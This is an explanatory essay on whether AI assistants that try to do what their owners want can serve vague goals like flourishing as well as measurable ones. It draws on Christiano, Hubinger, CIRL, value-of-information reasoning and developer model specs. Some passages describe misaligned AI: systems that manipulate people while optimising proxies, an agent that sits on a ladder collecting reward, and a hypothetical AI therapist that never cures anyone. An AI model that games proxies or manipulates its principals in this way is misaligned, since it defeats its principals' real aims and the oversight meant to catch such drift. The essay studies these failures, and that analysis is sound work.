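# Can an AI assistant that tries to do what we want serve vague goals as well as measurable ones?

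## What is the disagreement about?

People who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence disagree about whether AI assistants will help equally well with every kind of goal. Some goals, such as raising revenue or shortening delivery times, are easy to measure. Others, such as living well or becoming wiser, have no agreed measure, and the people who hold them often cannot say exactly what they mean. One camp fears that AI will shift the world toward measurable goals, even if every assistant faithfully tries to do what its owner wants. The other camp answers that a faithful assistant would handle a vague wish much as a good human helper does, by asking about it and using common sense. Both camps assume that the assistant is trying to do what its owner wants, so an AI that games a metric against its owner's wishes is a separate problem.

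Suppose the owner of a small chain of bakeries asks an AI assistant for 10% more revenue next quarter, and her brother asks the same assistant to help him flourish. The assistant can start on the bakeries straight away by changing a price, checking sales at the end of the week, and keeping the prices that sell more. At the end of the quarter, she can check the accounts to see whether it worked. It is much less clear how the assistant should start helping her brother. He might mean spending more time with his children or finishing his novel, and he may well not have worked out which. If he feels better in three months, he could be flourishing, or the spring weather could simply have improved his mood.

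Researchers call the person or organisation an assistant works for its principal, so both siblings are principals. The sister has a measurable goal, or crisp target, meaning that anyone can check easily, soon and without much dispute whether she has reached it. The brother has a vague goal, meaning that he has not settled what it consists of. If the assistant stops aiming at his flourishing and instead tries to raise the score he gives his mood each evening, that score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure.

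### What it means for an assistant to be trying

Both camps assume that the AI has what Paul Christiano calls intent alignment. Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in December 2021 that an AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do.

The word "trying" limits the definition to the assistant's motive and leaves out its knowledge and skill. An intent-aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. It can also notice a side effect but not know its principal well enough to realize she would hate it. Teaching it more about her makes it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

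In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its principal likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, and he uses a distinction from philosophy to explain why. The statement "it is trying to do what she wants" is false *de re*, as a claim about the particular thing the assistant is doing, because she does not want apples. It is true *de dicto*, as a claim about the assistant's aim, because the assistant is trying to get whatever she wants and is wrong about what that is. Intent alignment is the *de dicto* property, so an assistant can also misjudge, in good faith, whether to ask her about fruit first and still be aligned.

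The definition allows an assistant to be equally aligned with both siblings and still do far more for the sister. Christiano drew it narrowly on purpose, to separate getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right. Critics objected early on that this treats some urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values, as matters of mere competence, which makes them look less urgent than they are. Christiano answered that the problems differ in kind and that people should be able to discuss and rank them separately. He also conceded that "what the principal wants" is an even vaguer phrase than "trying". That vagueness causes most of the difficulty in helping the brother, though it hardly matters for the bakery owner.

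### Four properties that "vague" runs together

The brother's request is hard for several reasons at once. They are easier to see in cases where only one of them is present.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to make his web page better but has not decided whether he means quicker to load or quicker to read. Either would be easy to measure, the result would be available in seconds, and nobody else has a say because it is his page. His goal still has unsettled content, which is strictly speaking the only one of the four properties that makes a goal vague.

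Suppose a carmaker wants the nose of a new prototype to crumple by less than half a metre when it hits a wall at a given speed. The goal is precise, and the engineers can get an indisputable measurement as soon as the car stops. But each measurement is expensive because it destroys a hand-built car.

An investor wants the best return she can get on thirty-year bonds, held to maturity with every interest payment reinvested. The formula for the return is exact, a spreadsheet can calculate it for free, and nobody will dispute the result. Her problem is late feedback, because the last of the inputs arrives in thirty years. The bonds' market price is a useful hint in the meantime, but a good price in year three is compatible with a poor return in year thirty.

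Suppose two partners in a law firm ask their AI assistant to keep the office at a comfortable temperature. One means 19 degrees and the other means 23. Each knows what he wants, and a thermometer can measure the temperature immediately, but they would still disagree about whether the assistant had succeeded. Such disagreements between people are more common when the assistant works for an organisation than when it works for one person.

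Flourishing has all four properties. The brother has not decided what it consists of. Finding out how he is really doing would take long conversations or living with him. Some of what matters will not show for decades, and his wife may disagree with him about any of it.

The four cases are worth separating because asking questions, which the optimists want the assistant to do, helps with some more than others. One question to the owner of the web page resolves his case, but asking can't make a bond mature sooner. Asking the two partners mostly exposes their disagreement, and the carmaker needs a cheaper test, such as a good simulation, more than it needs a conversation.

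### Where the worry came from

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* gives the best-known version of the fear. He wrote it to counter the popular picture of a single malicious machine seizing power overnight, and its first half describes a slower failure. Suppose I want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. I can try many messages and see which ones work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever would persuade him. Now suppose I want to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the kind of society he hopes for. Trial and error won't work here, because I get no result to learn from. I have to understand what I am doing and why it would turn out well.

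Christiano lists pairs of goals in which the first is easy to measure and the second is hard. He contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, raising someone's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper with increasing real control over resources. He groups theהarder goals together, though they are hard in different ways. A prevented burglary is fairly definite but hard to count, whereas a good life is hard to measure and people also haven't settled what it consists of.

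The gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure is old. In Christiano's account, machine learning widens it by letting people try enormous numbers of strategies against any target they can measure. People build proxies for what they care about, and for a while they patch the proxies when they fail. Later, doing well on the proxies no longer achieves what people wanted. For example, corporations still deliver profit, but more and more of it comes from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces bring complaints down by suppressing them. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people turn that over to trial and error as well, aimed at another measurable objective. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting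 richer for some time.

This frightening story about measurable goals is about AI that doesn't try to do what we want. Christiano introduces it as one of the main problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", and its details fit. For example, investors end up with advisers who manipulate them into believing that their money has had an effect on the world, which no investor wants.

Christiano held to the same condition in the discussion below the essay. Tobias Baumann asked why powerful AI would make an old problem worse, since a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that AI need not be especially good at easy-to-measure goals. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with machine learning as it stood, which largely meant trying many things and doing more of what worked. He added that getting past this limitation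 would, in a real sense, require solving alignment. On that view, an assistant that could and did help Bob think through his vote would already be a large part of the solution.

Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) went through the scenario step by step to see whether the world could get stuck in it. Like Christiano, Clarke said that AI is better at easy-to-measure goals *assuming* nobody has a satisfactory solution to intent alignment. In a footnote, though, Clarke worried that this might be true even with such a solution, and left the question for later.

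Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described that possibility the same year in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*. In his example, engineers build an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, and presumably he also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in a generally good state. If the AI is much better at making money than at putting the world in a good state, Hubinger sees two ways for this to end badly. Pichai might give the AI a great deal of power to earn money for Google, without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he might realise this and give the AI that power anyway, because rival companies are using similar systems and Google has to keep up.

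Hubinger calls the problem "relatively independent" of intent alignment, at least of a naive version of it. He uses the example to show why it matters whether a system is about equally good at all the goals its principal might give it, which is a formal test he sets out earlier in the post. Nobody in the example is deceived, and the AI carries out each instruction in good faith. The harm comes from the AI being better at some instructions than others and receiving power because of the ones it does well.

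Other writers have since raised parts of this worry separately. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes as a rule of thumb that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei is writing about training rather than society, but if he is right, AI will tend to be better at tasks whose results are easy to check, which is the imbalance Hubinger's example depends on. Joe Carlsmith takes up the competitive part in a talk called *Can goodness compete?*, where he argues that good values might lose to values that simply maximise growth and power, even if the technical problem of alignment is solved.

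### The reply and the rejoinder

The optimistic reply also goes back to 2019. Rohin Shah, commenting under Christiano's essay, somewhat expected even the slow scenario to sort itself out by default, since people could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Applied to the brother and his obedient assistant, the reply runs like this:

1. An intent-aligned assistant that hears "help me flourish" is trying to help its principal flourish. It has no motive of its own for swapping in a mood score, and if it can see that he would object to the swap, it will not make it.
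2. It can tell that it does not yet know what he means. Where his answer would change what it does, and is worth the interruption, it asks him. Elsewhere it relies on common sense about what people tend to want.
3. His answers, and the thinking that the questions set off, narrow the goal down to something the assistant can act on.
4. Until then it avoids steps that he could not undo, so that early misunderstandings stay cheap.
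5. A more capable assistant does all of this better, which means that progress in AI helps the brother as well as the sister.

Step 2 holds only if assistants ask the questions worth asking and people are better off for having answered them. Step 3 assumes that the questions have something definite to uncover, which may not be true for someone who has never formed a view of what flourishing is. Step 5 depends on whether skill at tasks people can check carries over to tasks nobody can check.

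The reply is about how well the assistant serves the brother, while the rejoinder is about how much of the world people like him will control after a few decades of competing with people like his sister. The two do not flatly contradict each other, because he could get excellent help and still fall behind.

1. Grant that the assistant tries equally hard for both siblings.
2. AI developers find it easiest to train for results that they can check, so the same effort achieves more for the sister.
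3. Even with equal ability, the brother has to spend time working out what he wants, and his sister's assistant is changing prices in the meantime.
4. Her gains are money, which she can put into more bakeries and more AI. Over many rounds, principals with goals like hers come to hold a growing share of resources.
5. Principals who care about both kinds of goal, like Pichai in Hubinger's example, come under pressure to hand over the measurable part first, along with the power to pursue it.
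6. The world therefore drifts toward measurable goals, although every assistant was trying throughout to do what its principal wanted.

Step 2 requires a real gap in ability that lasts as models improve. Steps 4 and 5 require competition strong enough for small advantages to compound. A rich company with no close rival, or a government that taxes the winners, might weaken that competition. The argument also requires that the brother cannot copy his sister. If he can have his assistant gather money now and decide for himself later what flourishing is, he may lose very little by being undecided. Alignment researchers call the idea that he can do this the strategy-stealing assumption.

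## How would a good assistant act on a vague request?

The optimistic reply depends on how the assistant would treat the brother. Optimists expect it to do roughly what a sensible friend with unlimited free time would do, not to have a theory of the good life. Such a friend can help a lot just by suggesting good next steps.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him flourish, and has given it his calendar and files. The assistant starts with what they show: he has two children, works until eight most evenings, and last opened his novel in March. It also considers what people usually mean by such a request. Hardly anyone who asks to flourish wants a bigger following online, for example, so it can rule out most of the possible readings without asking him. The two likely readings left are that he wants more time with his children and that he wants to finish the novel.

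Some steps make sense on either reading. A shorter working day would free up time for both the novel and the children, so the assistant can help him write to his manager this afternoon. Other steps favour one reading at the expense of the other. A three-month writing residency abroad would be excellent for the novel and bad for the children, so the assistant should ask whether he wants it. He will probably find that easier to answer than a question about the meaning of flourishing.

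The assistant tries something small, such as keeping two evenings a week free for writing, before it suggests anything drastic. After a month it asks him how it went and looks at how he spent the time. If he spent every writing evening building dens with the children, the assistant has learned something he might not have been able to tell it, and it changes the plan. After a year of this, he could be living a good deal better than before, even if neither of them can define flourishing.

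### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asked about everything would be unbearable, so it needs a way to decide when to interrupt. In his example of the assistant that buys fruit, Christiano says it should consider how important the decision is to its principal, how confident it is in its current guess, and how annoying the question would be.

Decision theorists have a standard way to combine these considerations, which they call the value of information. It is how much better a decision can be expected to turn out if the person making it gets an answer first. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the assistant gives to reading $r$ of the request, and let $U(a,r)$ be how good plan $a$ would be if that reading were right. If the assistant acts at once, it picks the plan with the highest average worth across the readings. If it asks first, it hears some answer $m$, updates its probabilities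 to $p(r \mid m)$, and picks the best plan in the light of those. The value of information is the difference:

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_m p(m)\,\max_a \sum_r p(r \mid m)\,U(a,r) \;-\; \max_a \sum_r p(r)\,U(a,r)$$

The assistant should ask when this is larger than the burden of the question, which includes the annoyance Christiano describes. Importance affects the comparison through $U$, because a decision matters more when the wrong plan is much worse than the right one, and confidence affects it through $p$.

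Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant gives a probability of 0.6 to the children and 0.4 to the novel. A plan that matches what the brother meant is worth 10, and a mismatched plan is worth 2. If the assistant acts at once, it should choose the plan for the children, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If asking a question first lowers the value by 1 and he answers correctly, the assistant can choose the matching plan and get 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask.

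But he may be wrong about what he wants. If he names the right reading only 75% of the time, following his answer is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for the annoyance of being asked. That is still slightly better than the 6.8 the assistant could get without asking. If he is right only 60% of the time, following his answer is worth 6.8 even before subtracting the annoyance, so asking annoys him without improving the result.

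When a request has two possible readings, the value of the user's answer to a clarifying question is $(q - p) \times g$, where $p$ is the assistant's confidence in its best guess, $q$ is the chance that the user's answer is right, and $g$ is the difference in value between a matching and a mismatched plan. If $q$ is below $p$, the answer is worth nothing. In the illustration, $p$ is 0.6 and $g$ is 8, so if asking loses 1 unit of value, it is worthwhile only when the user is right more than 72.5% of the time.

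Asking is therefore only as useful as the principal's self-knowledge, which a cleverer assistant can't simply supply. It can choose questions he is better at answering, as it did with the residency. Repeating a question is less useful than it seems, because someone with a mistaken picture of himself will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

The formula treats his answer purely as evidence about his goal, so it implies that the assistant should ignore what he tells it once it can predict him better than he can describe himself, because $p$ is then higher than $q$. Most people would say that his answer is also a decision, and that he is entitled to make it even if he is wrong.

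An assistant can sometimes try a plan instead of asking a question. Suppose it sets up the plan for the children so that he can drop it after a month, which makes a wrong guess worth 8 instead of 2. Acting at once then yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, which is better than asking even if his answer is certain to be right. This is why a good assistant takes reversible steps first. This approach works only if somebody notices within the month that the plan is wrong, so it helps little with the parts of a good life whose results take decades to show.

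The assistant also has to know which steps are reversible, and that depends on what he values. If he takes the residency and then comes home to his old job, his employer would say everything is back to normal. But if flourishing meant being around while his children were small, he has lost three months he can't get back. If the assistant is only a little unsure about his values, it can avoid steps that are irreversible on any likely reading of them. But when it is very unsure, almost every option, including doing nothing, is irreversible on some reading.

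### A game in which only one player knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of assistant as a robot playing a game with a human, now usually called an assistance game. At the start, the human learns θ, a number or set of numbers that determines what she wants. The robot doesn't see θ and has only a probability for each value it might take. Both players then act, watch each other act, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ.

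The robot scores only when the human does, so it gains by finding out what she wants, and she gains by teaching it. Nobody has to program it to ask questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the two can play as well as possible using only the present state of the world and the robot's current beliefs about θ, so the robot can forget the rest of the history as long as it keeps those beliefs up to date.

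"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" improves on an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person and works out what reward would make her behaviour sensible. The older method has one flaw that is easy to fix, which is that a robot watching someone in the morning could learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to want her to have coffee. The other flaw is that the method assumes she acts as if the robot weren't there. If she just makes her own coffee efficiently, the robot learns little. She would teach it more by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare beans, and the robot could ask about the button with the steam symbol.

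One of their examples shows how much this can matter. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ, which is between 0 and 1, and each staple at 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so she very slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began with no idea about θ can tell from this that she prefers paperclips, but not how slightly, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1, but the robot takes her to be indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 from her own work and gains her 3.2 from the robot's.

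Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task. When the human took the most rewarding route, the robot learned where the best spot was and little else. When she took a route designed to teach, which passed through more than one good area, it learned much more accurately what she valued. Likewise, an assistant will learn more from the brother if he tells it or deliberately shows it what he values than if it only watches him get through an ordinary week.

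The model favors the optimists by assuming that the human sees θ before the first move and that θ never changes. In the earlier illustration, this means $q$ is 100%. But the brother hasn't seen his own θ, and he may not have one.

### Mistaking means for ends

Most of what an assistant can observe is people going about their lives, not teaching it in this way, so it has to guess why they do what they do.

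*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

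A common way to train AI on human preferences systematically gets this wrong. Developers show people pairs of short stretches of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. The method assumes that people prefer the stretch that contains more of what they want. In practice people also care about where a stretch leads, as Alice does if she is thinking of her health. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people choose this way, and they compare single steps that together connect every situation, the method learns how promising each situation is instead of how good it is in itself. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so the assistant can't fix the error by watching Alice for longer.

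An assistant that gets credit for moving toward a goal can fail to reach it. Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example in which this happens. There are three situations: an ordinary one worth 0 per step, an unpleasant but necessary one worth −1, and the goal, worth some large amount. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary situation and tends to be stuck there for a long time.

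Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the ordinary situation succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that understands what the person wants completes the circuit about once every 102 steps. Each circuit earns the person 19 (20 for the goal minus 1 for the unpleasant situation), or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the agent has wrongly learned that the unpleasant situation is worth 1. By its estimate, staying there earns 1 per step, while completing the circuit earns about 0.21. So it stays there forever, and the person gets −1 at every step, which is the worst result any strategy could produce.

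Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. One AI was trained on a reward function learned from people's judgements. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it was rewarded for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. Because cured patients stop coming, an AI that had learned to value the one-minute successes might keep collecting them and never cure anyone.

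The therapist is hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues point out that any decent company would notice and fix that fault. Their theorem about slight errors covers only the three-situation example. The failure requires a goal that people can't reach often and an unpleasant means that they can repeat as much as they like. But Marklund and colleagues expect it to occur more widely, and the brother's life may offer an example. He works late because he wants to afford time off. An assistant that learned only from his calendar could conclude that he likes working late and find him more to do.

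Many common means to people's goals are easy to measure. Salary, hours at a desk and steps walked all leave records, but the goals they serve mostly don't. An assistant that infers goals from records could therefore mistake the means for the goals and drift toward measurable targets, even if nobody asked it to.

The assistant can fix this sort of mistake by asking a question. Alice knows whether she likes vegetables, even if she can't define a good life. Her answer is likely to be right, so asking is worth the trouble. But an assistant that treats what it has learned as settled will see no reason to ask.

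### Helping someone think without knowing the answer

How much does an assistant need to understand about the brother before it can help him? Christiano compared two possibilities in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay for the explainer site Arbital. In ambitious value learning, the AI works out what the brother wants over the very long run, well enough to carry on without him if he died tomorrow. It might spend years on projects he would never have thought of. In narrow value learning, the AI picks up the smaller goals he is already pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and corrects only errors that he would recognise as errors.

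The post *What is narrow value learning?* treats the difference between narrow and ambitious value learning as one of degree. Learning what food someone likes covers a tiny range of situations, while working out their life goals and helping to achieve them in both the short and the long term covers a very wide one. A request for help flourishing is close to the ambitious end of that scale.

That seems to be a problem for the optimists, because ambitious value learning is hard. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. In situations nobody has faced before, they may not yet have any standard to judge by. Christiano himself doubted that "what I want" always refers to a single thing.

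He argued that narrow learning can take people much further than it first appears. Some of a person's intermediate goals are clear even if his final ones aren't. The brother wants to stay in control of the AI he uses, could do with more money, and would like to understand himself better. An assistant can use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals without knowing what flourishing is.

His argument about deliberation applies most directly to the brother. When people think through a hard question, they may forget a consideration, count another twice, or decide late at night because they are sick of the subject. These mistakes go against what they are trying to do while they think, so an assistant can catch them without having a view about what they should decide. If the brother is weighing up the residency and has forgotten that his daughter starts school that month, the assistant can remind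 him without knowing whether he ought to go.

Christiano then suggested that this process could supply the missing definition. Under this definition, an outcome is valuable to the extent that the person would judge it valuable after deliberating at length with good advice. Philosophers would call these judgments the person's preferences on reflection. The assistant can aim to satisfy them before it knows what they are, just as it can aim to get the fruit its principal prefers before it knows which fruit that is. Christiano also thought that modest help might add up, because a person with good short-term assistance can make and carry out plans that would otherwise be beyond them.

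He himself raised the difficulty that a sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than any human, but an assistant that only fixes recognisable mistakes would not use such plans. The brother probably loses more from this than his sister does, because she can accept a strategy she doesn't understand and judge it by the accounts afterwards.

Another difficulty is that an assistant that helps people think can also influence what they conclude. Reminding him of the school term is safe enough, but an assistant that takes part in his deliberation will also suggest reasons, choose which to mention first, and sometimes construct an argument he has never heard. Even if the assistant is sincere, its argument could be wrong and very persuasive. He would then think his old view was a mistake, and the assistant would take his agreement as a sign that it had helped.

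So Christiano's argument is strongest where people can tell a mistake from a change of mind. He was cautious about other cases, and ended the Arbital essay by admitting that researchers did not yet understand very well how narrow learning relates to the larger problem of controlling AI.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents about how they want their models to behave, which include much of this procedure as instructions. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way, and experiments are needed to find out how often the models actually ask for clarification.

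*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, tells Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may well want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. Claude should also look for the aim behind the request. A person who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them. It should also respect standards the person wouldn't think to state, such as staying in the same programming language.

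Claude should act on the most plausible interpretation of a request and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. It should also avoid assuming too much about what someone "really" wants. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so, but it should then try to fix it his way, because he has the right to make decisions within his own life. This keeps the assistant from trusting its own guess over the user's word.

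Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. They consider it acceptable for someone to rely on Claude if that person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and that is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. To judge what is good for people, Claude should draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom, much as the optimists appeal to common sense. By that standard, flattery and isolation generally count as harmful, and moralising as disrespectful.

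OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives similar guidance, with more detail for cases where the assistant can take actions. It tells models to consider a user's plausible unstated goals and to assume, unless they learn otherwise, that he wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, which spares him trivial questions. Models should also assume that he has a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, truth and the general flourishing of humanity. When his intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that fits several interpretations or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask where appropriate.

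When an assistant acts for a user whose goals or values are unclear, it should limit the expected harm from misunderstandings that he couldn't reverse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants his inbox cleared of old promotional emails and of newsletters he doesn't read. The model offers to archive the emails so that he can recover them, and to show him the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

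For longer jobs, the model and the user should first agree on what it may do, what it may spend, and when it must stop and check. OpenAI wants that agreement to settle the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values, which is close to asking only questions whose answers would change the plan. It also warns that someone who has to confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of approving everything. Asking too many questions can therefore make users' answers less reliable as well as annoy them.

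OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists an August 2026 update that mainly concerns teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can and can't do. The notes also describe an October 2025 addition that bears more directly on the brother. Under it, models should support a person's connections to the wider world, even if he sees the assistant as a companion, and should avoid encouraging him to depend on it emotionally.

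OpenAI separates thinking about someone's long-term goals from acting on them more firmly than Anthropic's passages on helpfulness do. Under its rules, a model can advise a user about a difficult colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. It also can't do anything else outside the agreed scope, even if that seems to be in the user's best interest. So if the brother has asked only for ideas, an assistant that follows these rules can find the residency, tell him what he would miss at home, and help him think it over, but it can't send the application until he tells it to.

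## Is there a definite aim behind a wish to flourish or become wiser?

The optimistic reply works only if the brother's answers narrow his goal enough for the assistant to act on it. But he may be unable to say what he means by flourishing because he does not yet mean anything definite. In that case, good questions would not be uncovering an aim he already has, which is how people often picture the process.

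Some vague requests have a definite aim behind them. A woman asks her hairdresser for "something different", rejects four photographs at a glance and accepts the fifth. She couldn't have described the haircut, but she would have picked it out in whatever order he showed her the photographs. The brother could be asked whether his flourishing would include the novel if writing it meant missing most of his children's bedtimes for two years. He might say yes on Monday and no on Thursday without being wrong on either day. If so, there is no definite aim for the assistant to discover, and the optimists need another account of what its questions are for.

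### Working out what an end consists of

Philosophers have such an account, much of it from an argument about Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. In his example, a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that Aristotle's phrase for what we do deliberate about covers two things. One is an ordinary means, such as a cloak for someone who is cold. People know what being warm is before they look for a cloak. The other is a constituent, something whose existence itself counts as achieving part of the end.

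A pay rise would be a means to the brother's flourishing. Evenings with his children might be a constituent of it, more a part of his flourishing than a cause of it. He can't choose constituents by asking which would produce flourishing most efficiently, because he is still deciding what his flourishing consists of. Wiggins reads Aristotle as treating that decision as partly an intellectual problem, which a person can handle well or badly. Kolnai (1962), in *Deliberation is of Ends*, had already defended the broader idea that people reason about their goals as well as about how to reach them.

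Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, uses the term "specification" for the relation between a vaguer end and a more definite one. He distinguishes it from deducing an action from a rule and from finding means to a goal. The brother might go from "I want to flourish" to "I want to finish the novel and still be home for bedtime." The second wish is a more definite version of the same end. It doesn't follow logically from the first, and it isn't a way of bringing the first about.

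This raises the worry that he could specify his end any way he liked. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, addresses that problem, and the answer depends on the person's other ends. If the brother also wants to be a loyal friend and to stay married, some versions of flourishing fit his life much better than others. An assistant can point out that his new definition leaves no room for the friend he calls every Sunday, and ask whether he meant that.

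There is no set answer against which to check what it means to flourish or become wiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* entry notes that people can want a successful career, or want to be loyal to their friends, without being clear what either requires. It says that reflection on such aims has no straightforward test of success and that people often can't tell when they have finished. Some philosophers and many social scientists conclude that nobody can reason about final ends at all. But people plainly do try to get clearer about the largest things they want, and it is hard to see how they could do so without reasoning.

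Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, thinks that Wiggins and others have misread Aristotle. On her reading, Aristotle reserved "deliberation" for practical matters within our power, and he thought our ultimate ends come from human nature, so we can search for them and try to define them but not choose them. Whether or not she is right about Aristotle, if human nature fixes what flourishing is, there could be a right answer about it even if the brother had no settled preference, much as there is a right answer about his blood pressure. His assistant would then have to learn what is good for people in general as well as what he thinks.

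Software designers have run into the same dispute. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) asks how a system could elicit people's "correct" preferences, and arrives at rival theories of what makes a life go best: pleasant experiences, fulfilled desires, or a list of things worth having even if one doesn't want them. These theories overlap. Hedonists often grant that some pleasures matter more than others, and desire theorists grant that fulfilling a misguided desire does a person little good. So the assistant can often act without choosing between them. If the brother hates his late evenings at the office, wants them to end and is losing friends over them, all three theories favour a shorter day.

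### Questions that change the answer

If deliberation partly settles what the brother wants, then an assistant that takes part in the deliberation partly settles it too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect decades of research on how people's preferences depend on how they are asked. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than how many die, though the odds are identical. They express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The order of survey questions also changes people's answers.

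Choosing can also change what a person prefers. People often come to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most when the preference was weak or uncertain to begin with, as the brother's is. They conclude that asking people for their preferences helps form those preferences. If the assistant asks the brother whether he would like two evenings a week for writing and he says yes, he may care more about the novel by the end of the month partly because he said yes.

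It is hard to think of a neutral question. The assistant could open with "What would you like to have made by the time you're sixty?" or "Who would you like to be close to when you're sixty?" Both are fair questions, but the first steers him toward his work and the second toward his relationships. A completely open question doesn't help much, because he will answer with whatever is on his mind, which at nine on a Tuesday evening is probably work.

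The value-of-information formula doesn't reveal this problem. If a reading becomes right because he chooses it, any answer he gives is certain to be right. With the numbers from the earlier illustration, the question is worth $(1 - 0.6) \times 8 = 3.2$, even if the assistant phrased it so that he was bound to choose the novel. Using the formula means assuming that his goal existed before the question, so a leading question gets the same value as an honest one.

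The brother doesn't make up his answers out of nothing, though. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so an assistant should treat preferences as proxies for these and not as the target. The brother might choose the children over the novel today and choose differently next week, but if he adds that his own father was never home, he has given the assistant a reason that will probably still hold then and that bears on many other decisions.

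The assistant can also apply the test that the haircut passes. It can ask the brother the same question a few weeks apart, framed in opposite ways, tell him that it has done so, and rely only on what he says both times. This makes any one phrasing less decisive, but he and the assistant will still have shaped the result together. The optimists can accept this, because their reply strictly requires only that his goal become definite, even if it wasn't at first. But they lose an independent check. The woman's reaction to her haircut shows whether the hairdresser understood her, while the brother's agreement with a definition his assistant helped him write is much weaker evidence that it helped him well.

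### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes the hardest cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her best-known example is having a first child. She argues that nobody can know what being a parent will be like for them until they become one, and that becoming one may change what they care about most.

Suppose the brother had asked his assistant fifteen years ago whether he should have children. At the time he wanted to travel and write, and his plans did not include children. An assistant that went by what he wanted then would have advised against having them. One that predicted what he would say now would have advised in favour, because he can't imagine life without them. But had he stayed childless, he might by now be equally glad of his books and his freedom, and approve of that choice instead.

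Better prediction doesn't settle which of these men the assistant should have served. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person goes by his present aims or by everything he expects to want over his life. Here the second option is unclear too, because what he will want depends on what he chooses. Reports from a million other parents would have helped him with practical matters such as sleep and money, but on Paul's view he could not have learned from them what being a parent would be like for him. Paul suggests that people can instead make such a choice by asking whether they want to find out who they would become. An assistant could ask him that question and make sure he had the facts, but he would have to answer it himself.

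Most decisions aren't like this. Finishing work at six instead of eight won't turn him into someone else. But people who ask for help to flourish or become wiser are often asking to change, so they will more often face choices that could change who they are than people who want higher revenue will.

### What he would want on reflection

Christiano proposed that the assistant aim at whatever the brother would judge valuable after long deliberation with good advice. Philosophers have a similar practice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls laundering desires. One popular version counts only the desires that a person would keep if he knew the facts and thought calmly about them. If the brother wants the residency only because he believes his family can come along, and they can't, the assistant should not follow that desire.

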